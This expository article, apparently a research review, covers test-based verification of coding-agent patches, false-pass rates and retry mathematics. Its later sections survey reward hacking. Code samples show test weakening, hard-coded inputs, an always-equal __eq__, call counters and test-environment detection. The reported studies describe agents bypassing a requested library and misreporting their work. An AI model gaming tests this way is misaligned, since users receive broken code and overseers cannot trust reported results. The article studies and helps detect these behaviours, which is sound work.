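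Agentless (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applied selection to whole repositories. Its scaffold samples several patches, filters out those that break the project's existing tests, and runs a model-written test meant to reproduce the bug. It then counts how often each remaining patch occurs, ignoring superficial differences such as formatting, and submits the most common one.

TEX also runs every test against every patch, but returns the results to the agents so that they can revise their work. Each of the four agents writes one test and one patch, which gives 16 results. An agent sees how its test did on all four patches and how its patch did on all four tests. A test that fails on every patch is probably too strict, and a patch that fails most of the tests probably doesn't fix the bug.

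Three rounds of this improved the tests much more than the patches. On SWT-Bench Verified, which scores tests that models write for reported bugs, the success rate rose from 77.4% to 84.4%. It reached 86.4% when the scaffold discarded tests that passed on the old code and chose the remaining test that passed on the most patches. The resolved rate for patches rose only from 57.8% to 59.8%, or about nine tasks, at 12 times the cost of a single agent. Gokul and colleagues ran each condition once, so chance could explain a difference that small. The share of tasks with at least one correct patch didn't rise, which suggests that the agents mostly improved on tasks that one of them could already solve.

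### What a pass is worth

How far a scaffold should trust a passing patch depends on the task as well as the tests. For a given task, let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, s the chance that a correct patch passes, and f the chance that a wrong patch passes. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability ps, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted patches that are correct is therefore

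ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a test suite passes 95% of correct patches (s = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.10), and an agent gets a task right 60% of the time. Of 1,000 attempts, 600 are correct and 570 of those pass, while 400 are wrong and 40 of those pass. So 570 of the 610 patches that pass, or 93%, are correct. On a harder task that the agent gets right only 5% of the time, about 48 of the 50 correct patches pass, but so do 95 of the 950 wrong ones. The share of passing patches that are correct falls to 33%, even though the suite's error rates haven't changed.

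A pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by s/f, which is 9.5 here. That is fairly strong evidence, but on the hard task it only turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 1 to 2. For a pass to be as trustworthy on the hard task as on the easy one, f would have to fall from 10% to about 0.35%. Eliminating false failures would barely help, since raising s to 1 only increases the share of passing patches that are correct from 33% to 34%.

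### Retrying until something passes

Suppose the scaffold starts from scratch after each failure and submits the first patch that passes. If the attempts are independent, a patch accepted on the tenth try is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result. Write A for the chance that an attempt passes, whether or not it is correct, so A = ps + (1 − p)f. After up to N tries, the chance of having submitted a correct patch is

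ps/A × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

The first factor is the share from before, and the second is the chance that anything passes. Making all N attempts and choosing at random among those that pass gives the same result, so stopping early saves money and loses nothing. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, the outcomes are:

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Tries allowed | Submits a correct patch | Submits a wrong patch | Submits nothing |
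|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 57% | 4% | 39% |
| 60% | 3 | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| 60% | 10 | 93% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 1 | 4.75% | 9.5% | 85.75% |
| 5% | 3 | 12% | 25% | 63% |
| 5% | 10 | 26% | 52% | 21% |

On the easier task, retrying is clearly worthwhile. On the hard task, ten tries raise the chance of a correct patch from 4.75% to about 26%, but also the chance of a wrong one from 9.5% to about 52%. A wrong patch scores the same as no patch on a benchmark, so the resolved rate would rise more than fivefold. But a wrong patch might harm a user who merges it. If that harm is more than half the benefit of a correct patch, each further try on the hard task does more harm than good on average, even if computation is free.

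Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how many tries are worthwhile when tests can pass wrong programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model, used the benchmark's original tests as the check, and judged correctness with HumanEval+, which has many more tests. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, and it fell to zero when the penalty was high enough.

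They also found that accepted programs were more often wrong when they came from later tries. The formula predicts this for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, though not for a single task. Suppose half the tasks are like the easy one above and half are like the hard one. Of the patches accepted on the first try, 82% are correct. On the second try, the figure falls to 73% because many easy tasks are already finished. On the tenth, it is 34% because nearly all the remaining tasks are hard.

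The first factor in Iyengar's formula also limits the accuracy a model can reach by retrying. If only 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, no number of retries will let it match a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on a single attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however often they retried.

The false-pass rate depends on who wrote the code, too. On HumanEval's original tests, Iyengar found that 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless found that a pass is more trustworthy when it comes from a stronger model. Both can be true, because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs in the first place. If the two models were right 10% and 85% of the time and the tests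 accepted every correct program, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct and 95% of the strong one's. (These two accuracies are invented for the example.)

### Attempts that depend on each other

After a failure, coding agents usually edit the same patch instead of starting over, so each attempt depends on the one before. This can make a later passing result more or less trustworthy.

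Feedback helps when it raises p, as it did in the page-count example. If a failure message on the hard task raised the chance of a correct second attempt from 5% to 20%, 70% of the patches accepted on that attempt would be correct, up from 33%.

But feedback can also raise f. Once the agent knows which value a test expects, it may special-case the tested input or unintentionally write a fix that is too narrow. If p stayed at 5% and f rose from 10% to 30%, only 14% of the accepted patches would be correct.

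Gokul and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback on 42 SWT-Bench tasks, again with four agents per task. When agents saw only the result of running their own test on their own patch, their tests' success rate reached 64.9% after two rounds and fell to 63.1% after the third. When they also saw results from the other agents' work, the rate rose from 58.3% to 66.7% over the three rounds. The drop is only three of 168 tests, so it is weak evidence that feedback from an agent's own test does harm. The agents that saw others' results finished only six tests ahead, but an advantage makes sense, because an agent whose patch fails its own test can't tell which of the two is wrong, and other agents' results can help it decide.

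Fresh attempts aren't fully independent either if they all start from the same misleading request. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted one false sentence into the descriptions of programming problems and left the hidden tests unchanged. For the online shop, the false sentence might be "The number of products is always a multiple of ten." A model then wrote 64 programs for each problem, and one was selected using tests written from the same description.

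With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the false sentence reduced the share of problems where at least one of the 64 programs was correct from 90.5% to 84.0%. The share where the tests selected a correct program fell about twice as far, from 85.8% to 72.0%. The generated tests less often included the inputs that contradicted the false sentence and would have exposed the mistake. Removing the sentence only from the test writer's prompt led to fewer wrong choices, whereas adding more tests or programs based on the misleading description recovered little of the loss. A separate test writer, as in ExecCritic, therefore helps less if the request is wrong.

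### How often real test suites are wrong

Researchers ran into false passes well before language models wrote patches. Earlier program-repair tools, such as GenProg, made many small changes to a faulty program and kept any version that passed its tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems. The overwhelming majority were wrong, and most of those amounted to deleting functionality. They also built Kali, a tool that could only delete functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as the other three.

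In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) used one test suite to repair programs written by students, and many of the repaired programs then failed a second, independent suite. Smith and colleagues called this overfitting, a machine learning term for when a model fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. Similarly, a patch can pass the tests used to create it without making the program behave as intended.

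SWE-bench has the same problem on a smaller scale. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches that the benchmark had counted as correct and found that 7.8% failed the developers' whole test suite, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They also generated new tests to compare the accepted patches with the human fixes. About 30% of the patches behaved differently, and in a sample of those that they inspected, 28.6% were certainly wrong. *UTBoost* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) added tests to 36 SWE-bench tasks and exposed 345 wrong patches that had passed the original tests.

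These figures give the share of accepted patches that are wrong, whereas f is the share of wrong patches that pass. If 50 of an agent's 100 patches pass, a tenth of those are wrong, and no correct patch fails, then the agent wrote 55 wrong patches, the 50 that failed and 5 that passed. That makes f roughly 9%, close to the 10% in the worked example.

False failures are harder to count, because someone has to establish that a rejected patch was correct. OpenAI did this in the 2026 audit that led it to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its reviewers examined 138 tasks that a strong model had often failed and judged that 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that required implementation details or features the issue didn't mention. The rate for all 500 tasks is certainly lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to have faulty tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study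 of large-scale repeated sampling, also reports false passes and false failures in software tests.

The average rate of false failures can be low even if correct patches almost never pass on a few tasks. If a developer's suite contains a test that no correct patch can pass, any patch that passes the suite is wrong, and more retries make the agent more likely to find one.

Some patches pass the tests even though the way the agent produced them gives little reason to trust them. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) scored 1,136 passing runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks by comparing each with other successful runs on the same task. They classified 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent had, for example, repeated failed edits blindly or never verified its work. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

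A lucky pass can still be a correct fix, and 15 of the 122 used unusual but valid approaches. In another 41, the agent seems to have made a partial fix that passed because of gaps in the tests. That would be 3.6% of all passing runs, but the classification is based on the steps the agent took, not on extra tests of the patch. A selector that uses only test results can't distinguish any of these runs from careful ones.

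### Whether better tests restore the gain

One could reply to Stroebl and colleagues that their result shows a limit of HumanEval's tests, and that retrying would work well with better ones. The formula supports this, since the ceiling rises towards 100% as f approaches zero. The practical question is then how far additional tests can reduce f without rejecting too many correct patches.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that generated tests cut the average false-pass rate on 300 programming problems from 8.27% to 2.11%. On the hard task from earlier, with s still at 0.95, this would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 38% to 70%. The extra tests also rejected some solutions previously judged correct on 134 of 257 problems, though usually only a few. Even if s fell to 0.80, the share would still be 67%, so on average the extra tests are worth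 adding.

An added test can never raise the false-pass rate, because a program must still pass all the old tests. But it can reject correct programs if it is too slow, ambiguous or outside the specification. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* suggests that when several different tests reject the same group of solutions, the solutions are probably flawed, whereas when a single test rejects many solutions known to be correct, the test is more likely to be at fault.

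More tests also help when a scaffold ranks programs by how many they pass. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) found steady improvement as the number of tests grew, especially for weaker models and harder problems. In *ACES* (2026), the gain levelled off at about 50 to 100 tests when every test counted equally. Giving more weight to tests that were consistent with the others worked better, and 100 weighted tests outperformed 500 unweighted ones. Weighting probably helps less when most of the tests share a mistake, because the mistaken tests will then agree with each other.

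With good enough tests, a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight attempts, used visible tests to select one, and scored that attempt on held-out tests.

| Benchmark | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
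| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The smaller model also needed about a quarter of the memory and finished sooner. This is consistent with the limit described by Stroebl and colleagues, which applies only when the stronger model's accuracy exceeds the weaker one's ceiling. A 3B model with eight attempts still scored lower than the 32B model on two of the four benchmarks. The larger model also had only one attempt, and it would presumably improve with eight.

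These results come from short, self-contained programs, for which a model can write and run hundreds of tests in seconds. A test for a repository may need a database or take minutes, and the expected behaviour is often less clear. Better tests can restore much of the gain from retrying, but they are harder to get for the work coding agents usually do.

### Scoring patches without running them

A trained model can rank candidate patches even when they all pass the tests or when the tests can't run. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read the full record of an agent's run and answer YES or NO to whether it resolved the issue. The run's score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 runs per task raised the share of tasks resolved on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash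 and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max.

The score is more informative than a pass or fail, but it still depends on tests, because Shum and colleagues used test results to label the training runs. If a test wrongly accepted a partial fix, SWE-RM learned from that run as a success. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 runs also sometimes made worse choices as the number of candidates grew, since a single wrong patch with a very high score can be chosen over a correct one.

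Scores that rank candidate patches well may still be poor for deciding whether to accept any of them. Two early versions of the scorer raised the resolved rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one was much better at separating successful runs from failed ones across the whole set. A scaffold that must sometimes submit nothing needs a scorer that can do this, because on a hard task the best of 32 patches may still be wrong.

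The number of attempts affects how strict the selector should be. Iyengar tested a different model that scores patches without running them, using a 32B agent's runs on SWE-bench Verified. With one run per task, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 cut the resolved rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected patches were correct and there were no others to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates the error rates from a small set of labelled tasks, used no filter for one run, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. These choices aim to maximise the resolved rate, but a developer who would rather receive no patch than a wrong one has reason to filter even a single attempt.

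## Ways to pass a check without doing the task

A scaffold that keeps whichever patch passes can't distinguish a correct fix from one that gets around the tests. Many wrong patches pass by accident because the tests have gaps. Others pass because the agent changed the test, tailored the program's answers to it, or put the working code somewhere the user didn't ask for. Researchers often call this second kind reward hacking, even when the agent receives no reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes reward hacking as a special case of a false pass, which is an output that passes the tests without solving the task.

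### Changing the test

An agent that can't find the page-count bug could edit the developer's test in several ways:

```python
assert page_count(25, 10) == 3      # the developer's test
assert page_count(25, 10) == 2      # expected value rewritten
assert page_count(25, 10) > 0       # assertion weakened

@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")   # test skipped
def test_partial_last_page(): ...
```

The agent could also delete the test. In each case, the suite exits with code 0 and the shop still loses its last five products. Pytest's summary shows "11 passed, 1 skipped" if the test is skipped and "11 passed" if it is deleted, but still shows "12 passed" if it is weakened or rewritten. Suppression comments and loosened settings similarly let code pass linters and type checkers without being fixed.

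Some edits to tests are legitimate. If the user asks for 20 products per page instead of 10, some expected values in the existing tests have to change. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, counts an edit to an existing test as reward hacking if it weakens the test or marks it to be skipped or expected to fail. It also records when the agent writes a new test that can't fail, but doesn't count this as hacking.

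Agents may weaken tests while trying to make them run. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), agents wrote tests meant to check how one part of a program calls another. Missing assertions made up more than 44% of the flaws in their tests in both Java and Python. When a strict assertion caused an error, the agents often removed or loosened it instead of fixing the cause of the error.

### Changing the program

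If the agent can't edit the tests, it can write code that treats the tested calls differently. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave agents tests that contradicted the task and identified three routes of this kind. Applied to `page_count`, they look like this:

```python
# Special-casing
def page_count(items, per_page):
    if (items, per_page) == (25, 10):
        return 3
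    return items // per_page

# An object that compares equal to anything
class Pages(int):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def page_count(items, per_page):
    return Pages(items // per_page)

# An answer that depends on the call count
calls = 0
def page_count(items, per_page):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    return 3 if calls == 1 else 2
```

The second version still computes two pages for 25 products, but the assertion `== 3` passes because Python uses the object's own definition of equality. The third version uses a counter, so it can pass tests that contradict each other, for example by requiring 3 and then 2 for the same call. Special-casing by input can't satisfy both tests because the input is identical.

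A program can also detect that it is running under a test and behave differently than it would in production. Pytest, for example, sets an environment variable named `PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST`, which the program can read. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists this trick and a subtler one. If a test requires a `DecodingError` for bad input, the agent can wrap the whole function so that every failure raises a `DecodingError`. The test passes, but a full disk now raises the same error as a damaged file.

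Sometimes the agent writes a general rule that happens to fit the tests:

```python
return items // per_page + items % 2
```

This adds a page whenever the number of products is odd. It gives the right answer for 20 and 25 products but the wrong one for 26. An agent could arrive at it by honest trial and error.

### Putting the behaviour somewhere else

The code that makes a test pass may be correct but in the wrong place. Suppose the shop's test opens a demo page in a browser and counts the page links:

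```python
# shop/paging.py, which the user asked the agent to fix
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page

# demo/catalogue.py, which the browser test opens
pages = (len(products) + 9) // 10
```

The demo's arithmetic is right and the test is unchanged, but all the other code in the shop that calls `page_count` still loses the last page.

### What a reviewer can see in the diff

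All these routes leave changed lines in the patch, but some are much easier to recognise than others.

| Route | What the diff shows | What the reviewer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted, skipped or weakened test | Changes to a test file | Whether the request justified them |
| Rewritten expected value | One changed value | Which value is right |
| Special-casing | Tested values inside the program | Whether they are ordinary constants |
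| Object equal to anything | A new `__eq__` method | Whether it ever returns false |
| Answer that depends on the call count | A counter that affects the result | Whether the function needs to remember earlier calls |
| Rule that happens to fit the tests | Ordinary code | Whether it works for other inputs |
| Behaviour in the wrong place | Ordinary code | Which copy the tests run |

A script can help detect special-casing. *TestJack* recommends extracting the numbers and strings from the patch, comparing them with those in the tests, and reading every match. Matches on values such as 0 or an empty string are usually harmless, but 25 in the body of `page_count` would need an explanation. This comparison can miss code that recognises an input by its length or by a hash (a short value computed from the input). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*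 (2026) includes both methods in its definition of special-casing.

For the last two rows of the table, reading the changed lines may not be enough. The reviewer has to try new inputs or trace which code the test reaches.

### A library that the tests never reached

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied misplaced behaviour at Microsoft. They asked agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of interface components, in the Angular web framework instead of React. The original's code, about 5,800 lines, served as the specification. The task description required a library of standalone, reusable components and explicitly ruled out monolithic demos.

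The experiment used 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column header to sort the rows. The table is a library, which a browser can't display by itself, so the tests need a demo application that uses it. Agents with access to the tests could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its source code. The original table passes all 222 tests, so an agent can pass them by copying the table correctly.

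The agents were two configurations of GitHub's Copilot CLI as sold to customers, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them, but the prompt described them as a development aid and "not as the goal". The third prompt left out this warning and told the agent to fix failures, rerun the tests, and exit once they passed and it had covered what the task required.

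Ma and colleagues then examined four parts of each table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. A part counted as bypassing the library if the demo contained its own version and never called the library's, or if the library had no version.

| Agent | Condition | Tests passed in each run, of 222 | Parts that bypassed the library, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
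| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests, no warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. They wrote their own unit tests, but these didn't cover the mouse and keyboard behaviour that the browser tests check. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough. Its library failed 33 of the 222 tests.

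With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the other run, GPT-5.5 read the test command's help text but never ran the tests, and finished in about nine minutes with a genuine library that scored 161. In seven of the 12 runs, at least one part bypassed the library. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.5 put everything in a single 1,758-line file with no library, but still listed standalone components, sorting, selection and resizing in its final message among the things it had implemented.

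### Disabling the library

To confirm which code the tests were running, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries. In one Claude run and one GPT-5.5 run, both with perfect scores, they replaced the library method that changes a column's width with one that does nothing, then reran the 29 resizing tests. In the Claude run, 12 failed, so the demo had been using the library. In the GPT-5.5 run, all 29 still passed, so those tests did not depend on the library's method.

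They repeated this for all 12 cases in which the library had its own version of a part but the demo didn't call it, and the scores never changed. Tests failed in all three cases they checked where the demo did use the library. Developers can do the same on their own projects by deliberately breaking the requested code. If every test still passes, the tests aren't checking that code.

The agents also stopped doing work that the tests didn't score. All three Claude runs without the tests included unit tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package. None of the six Claude runs with the tests included either, even when the demo used the library throughout. The agents' different choices of build tools may explain part of this.

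This is a small study of one task. Parts of the demo bypassed the library in two of Claude's six runs with the tests and five of GPT-5.5's, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison between runs with and without the tests also has a problem. None of the runs without the tests delivered a demo, so Ma and colleagues built one for each library to score it. Those agents therefore couldn't put the behaviour in a demo instead of the library. A fourth condition, in which the agent had to build a demo but couldn't run the tests, would show how much of the effect comes from the test results. The study is convincing evidence that a near-perfect score can hide an unused library, but not of how often this happens.

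### Visible and held-out tests in long tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar gap in 30 larger projects, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Held-out tests check combinations of features that the specification also requires. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the visible tests overstate the agent's success.

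Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their held-out scores varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two scores. The gap also tended to grow with the size of the project. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the gap's 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21), but the worst gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

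The most blatant case came from Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computed a hash of the input program, looked up the stored output and produced code that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and held-out pass rates a "reward hacking gap", but it is better read as a measure of how much the visible tests miss, because an unfinished program would show a gap even if the agent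 hadn't tried to cheat.

SpecBench's own case study supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, testing it against a standard suite of more than 900 programs. That suite checked only that valid programs worked. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters.

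Showing the agent some tests of combined features had mixed results. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 held-out tests. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points. More tests can reveal a missing connection between features, but the agent still has to be able to build that connection.

### Feedback without a reward

The compiler's lookup table looks like something a program would do to earn a reward, but the model's parameters stayed fixed throughout, as they do when an agent works for a user. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes reward hacking in training from reward hacking at inference, also called in-context reward hacking, in which a fixed model adapts to feedback in its context.

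*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an early demonstration in which one copy of a model graded college application essays and another copy revised them, for five rounds. With GPT-3.5, the grader's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. A separate copy of the grader that hadn't seen the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones, so the gap came from the repeated exchange. It was largest when the writer and the grader shared the same history. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

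Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in programming problems, so that both tests were wrong. After each attempt, the model saw one failing test, and hidden correct tests measured the quality of its program. All six models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse over successive rounds. In a typical failure, the model first wrote a correct program, then changed it to satisfy a wrong test that it had failed.

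Obvious special-casing was relatively rare in most of these models. More often, the model decided it had misunderstood the problem and solved a different one. A reviewer would see a plausible program with no suspicious constants.

These experiments show that feedback alone can lead a fixed model away from the user's goal, but not why. The three main possible explanations are habits from training, the user's instructions, and the selection of whatever passes.

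### Habits from training

Reinforcement learning with test-based rewards may teach a model to treat passing tests as the goal. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. After that shared training, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples and R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. On the same data-processing and programming tasks, with a prompt that didn't mention grading, V3 took an illegitimate shortcut 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time.

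The two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls the comparison suggestive evidence from one model family. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 took none on the standard tasks, though Thaman says their training included reinforcement learning.

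*COBALT* offers a closer comparison because Chen and colleagues examined the same model, Qwen3 8B, before and after reinforcement learning. When the tests were wrong, they counted 229 harmful edits by the original model and 855 by the trained one. Edits that hard-coded the tested values rose from 73 to 435. Part of the increase could reflect the trained model's greater skill, since it may have had more correct programs to break.

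The reward in that training came from the hidden tests, which were correct, so special-casing a visible test wouldn't normally have earned anything. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to trust feedback because the feedback in its training was reliable. When Chen and colleagues added training examples with misleading feedback, the count fell to 85.

There is also evidence that agents try shortcuts that can't work. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed every route to the answer from a set of coding environments. Nearly every model still searched for it in the repository's history, Git's internal storage and elsewhere on the disk. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. This explanation fits the behaviour, but developers also search a project's history for good reasons, and the models searched mostly on the hardest problems,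 where an agent has few other approaches to try.

### The user's instructions

An agent that special-cases the tests may be doing what the user asked. "Fix the code until the tests pass" doesn't rule this out, so the agent has to infer that the user wants more than passing tests.

The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model games a check. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's rate of gaming contradictory tests from 92% to 1% by changing only the instructions. Telling the model to stop and report a faulty test made the most difference. When they only removed the request to pass all tests, the rate stayed above 85%. In *Building to the Test*, Claude bypassed the library only when the prompt lacked the warning, but GPT-5.5 bypassed it in two of its three runs with the warning.

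Instructions work less well in other settings. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to improve a model's score on a public data set that contained a shortcut, such as near-copies of the test examples in the training data. The agents' final solutions exploited the shortcut in 60% of the judged runs. Adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered this to 54%. The rate fell from 62% to 38% for GPT-5.4 but did not change significantly for four agents.

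The agents usually knew they were taking a shortcut. Six of the seven showed this awareness in at least 88% of their exploiting runs. The prompt with the rule still asked for the best public score, so the agents had conflicting instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a warning often doesn't outweigh a numerical target, but it doesn't show that the target itself has no effect.

### Selection of whatever passes

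The third explanation is that an agent keeps editing while the tests fail and stops when they pass. It therefore discards honest attempts that fail and keeps any attempt that passes, whether or not that attempt does the task. This can happen without a bad habit or a misleading prompt.

Retrying a hard task raises the chance of submitting a wrong patch, as the earlier calculation showed, and some of those patches may special-case the tests. This can happen even if the model is no more likely to cheat on a later attempt than on the first.

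The C compiler in *SpecBench* is a real example. The scaffold repeatedly picked the best-scoring version so far and had the agent develop it further. An earlier version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The scaffold picked the lookup table instead because it scored 97% on the visible tests, so the user would have received a program that couldn't compile anything new.

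In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. They compared how often a program ran faster by itself with how often it also sped up a complete training job. The difference between the two rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Selection should widen the difference this way, although the agents also saw more feedback as the search went on.

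Selection can't be the whole explanation, because some agents planned to target the tests before any passing attempt could have influenced them. In *Building to the Test*, one GPT-5.5 agent was still reading the original table's code when it wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Before writing any code, a Claude agent planned to match every test name.

### Telling the explanations apart

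The three explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things about an agent's first attempt and what changes afterwards. Researchers could record every version of the program and check each for gaming, not just the version the agent submits.

If training causes models to game tests, a model should do so more after test-based reinforcement learning than before it, on its first attempt and with the same neutral prompt. The *COBALT* comparison is close to this test, but it measures edits over several rounds of feedback. A better experiment would measure first attempts and also train a third copy of the model on the same tasks without tests in the reward, to separate the effect of the reward from that of extra practice.

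Researchers could test how instructions affect an agent by keeping the model fixed and varying only the request. One prompt might ask for a working page count, another for passing tests, and a third might add that some tests could be wrong. A large difference between prompts on the first attempt would suggest that the wording caused it, since the agent wouldn't have seen any results yet.

Selection should affect only which attempt is submitted, not what the first attempts contain. If 2% of all attempts special-case the tests but a third of the submitted patches do, selection accounts for the increase. If the share of new attempts that special-case the tests rises from round to round, the agent is responding to the feedback. Submitting a randomly chosen attempt instead of the first one that passes would remove the effect of selection but not that of feedback.

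The remedy depends on the cause. Users can rewrite their instructions, and scaffold developers can change how their programs choose a patch, but only the company that trains the model can change what the model learned in training.

### Whether building to an honest test is reward hacking

Ma and colleagues found that agents honestly met every tested requirement and still failed to deliver the library. They argue that this isn't reward hacking, which most accounts describe as exploiting a test that is wrong or leaks its answers. Their tests asked for nothing incorrect, the agents couldn't read the source, and the prompts never made passing the tests the goal. In their view, the agents lack "validation self-awareness", meaning they don't check their work the way a user would unless someone supplies the check. This would also explain why, in the runs without those tests, agents relied on unit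 tests for something people operate with a mouse.

They leave open whether this is a failure of integrity or of competence. The agents' plans to satisfy the tests suggest they knew what they were doing, but their final messages describe library code that doesn't exist, which could mean they hadn't noticed it was missing.

The argument depends on how broadly one defines the term. The tests accurately measured the table's behaviour, but not whether it came from a reusable library, which the user had explicitly requested. By the definition in *The Verification Horizon*, passing tests without genuinely solving the task is enough, so the seven runs would count. They also count as gaming in the sense used here, because they passed the tests without doing what the user asked.

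The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. A developer can fix a test that leaks its answers, but here there was no leak, and hiding the tests completely would have brought back the incomplete libraries. It would be better for the developer to write the demo in advance, have it call only the library, and make it read-only. The agent could then run all 222 tests as often as it liked, but could pass them only through the library.

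## How often agents game their checks, and what changes the rate

Gaming is hard to count because a gamed pass and an honest one can produce identical test output. ImpossibleBench, an October 2025 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, alters the tests so that no honest solution can pass. Any agent that passes has broken its instructions, so gaming can be counted without guessing at the agent's motives.

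### Tests that no honest patch can pass

Zhong and colleagues used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests for each task in two ways. Applied to the online shop, the changes would look like this:

```python
# Original test
assert page_count(25, 10) == 3

# One-off version: one expected value is wrong
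assert page_count(25, 10) == 4

# Conflicting version: the same call needs two answers
assert page_count(25, 10) == 3
assert page_count(25, 10) == 4
```

An agent can pass the one-off version by writing a function that returns a wrong answer, but it can only pass the conflicting version by editing the test or using a trick such as a call counter.

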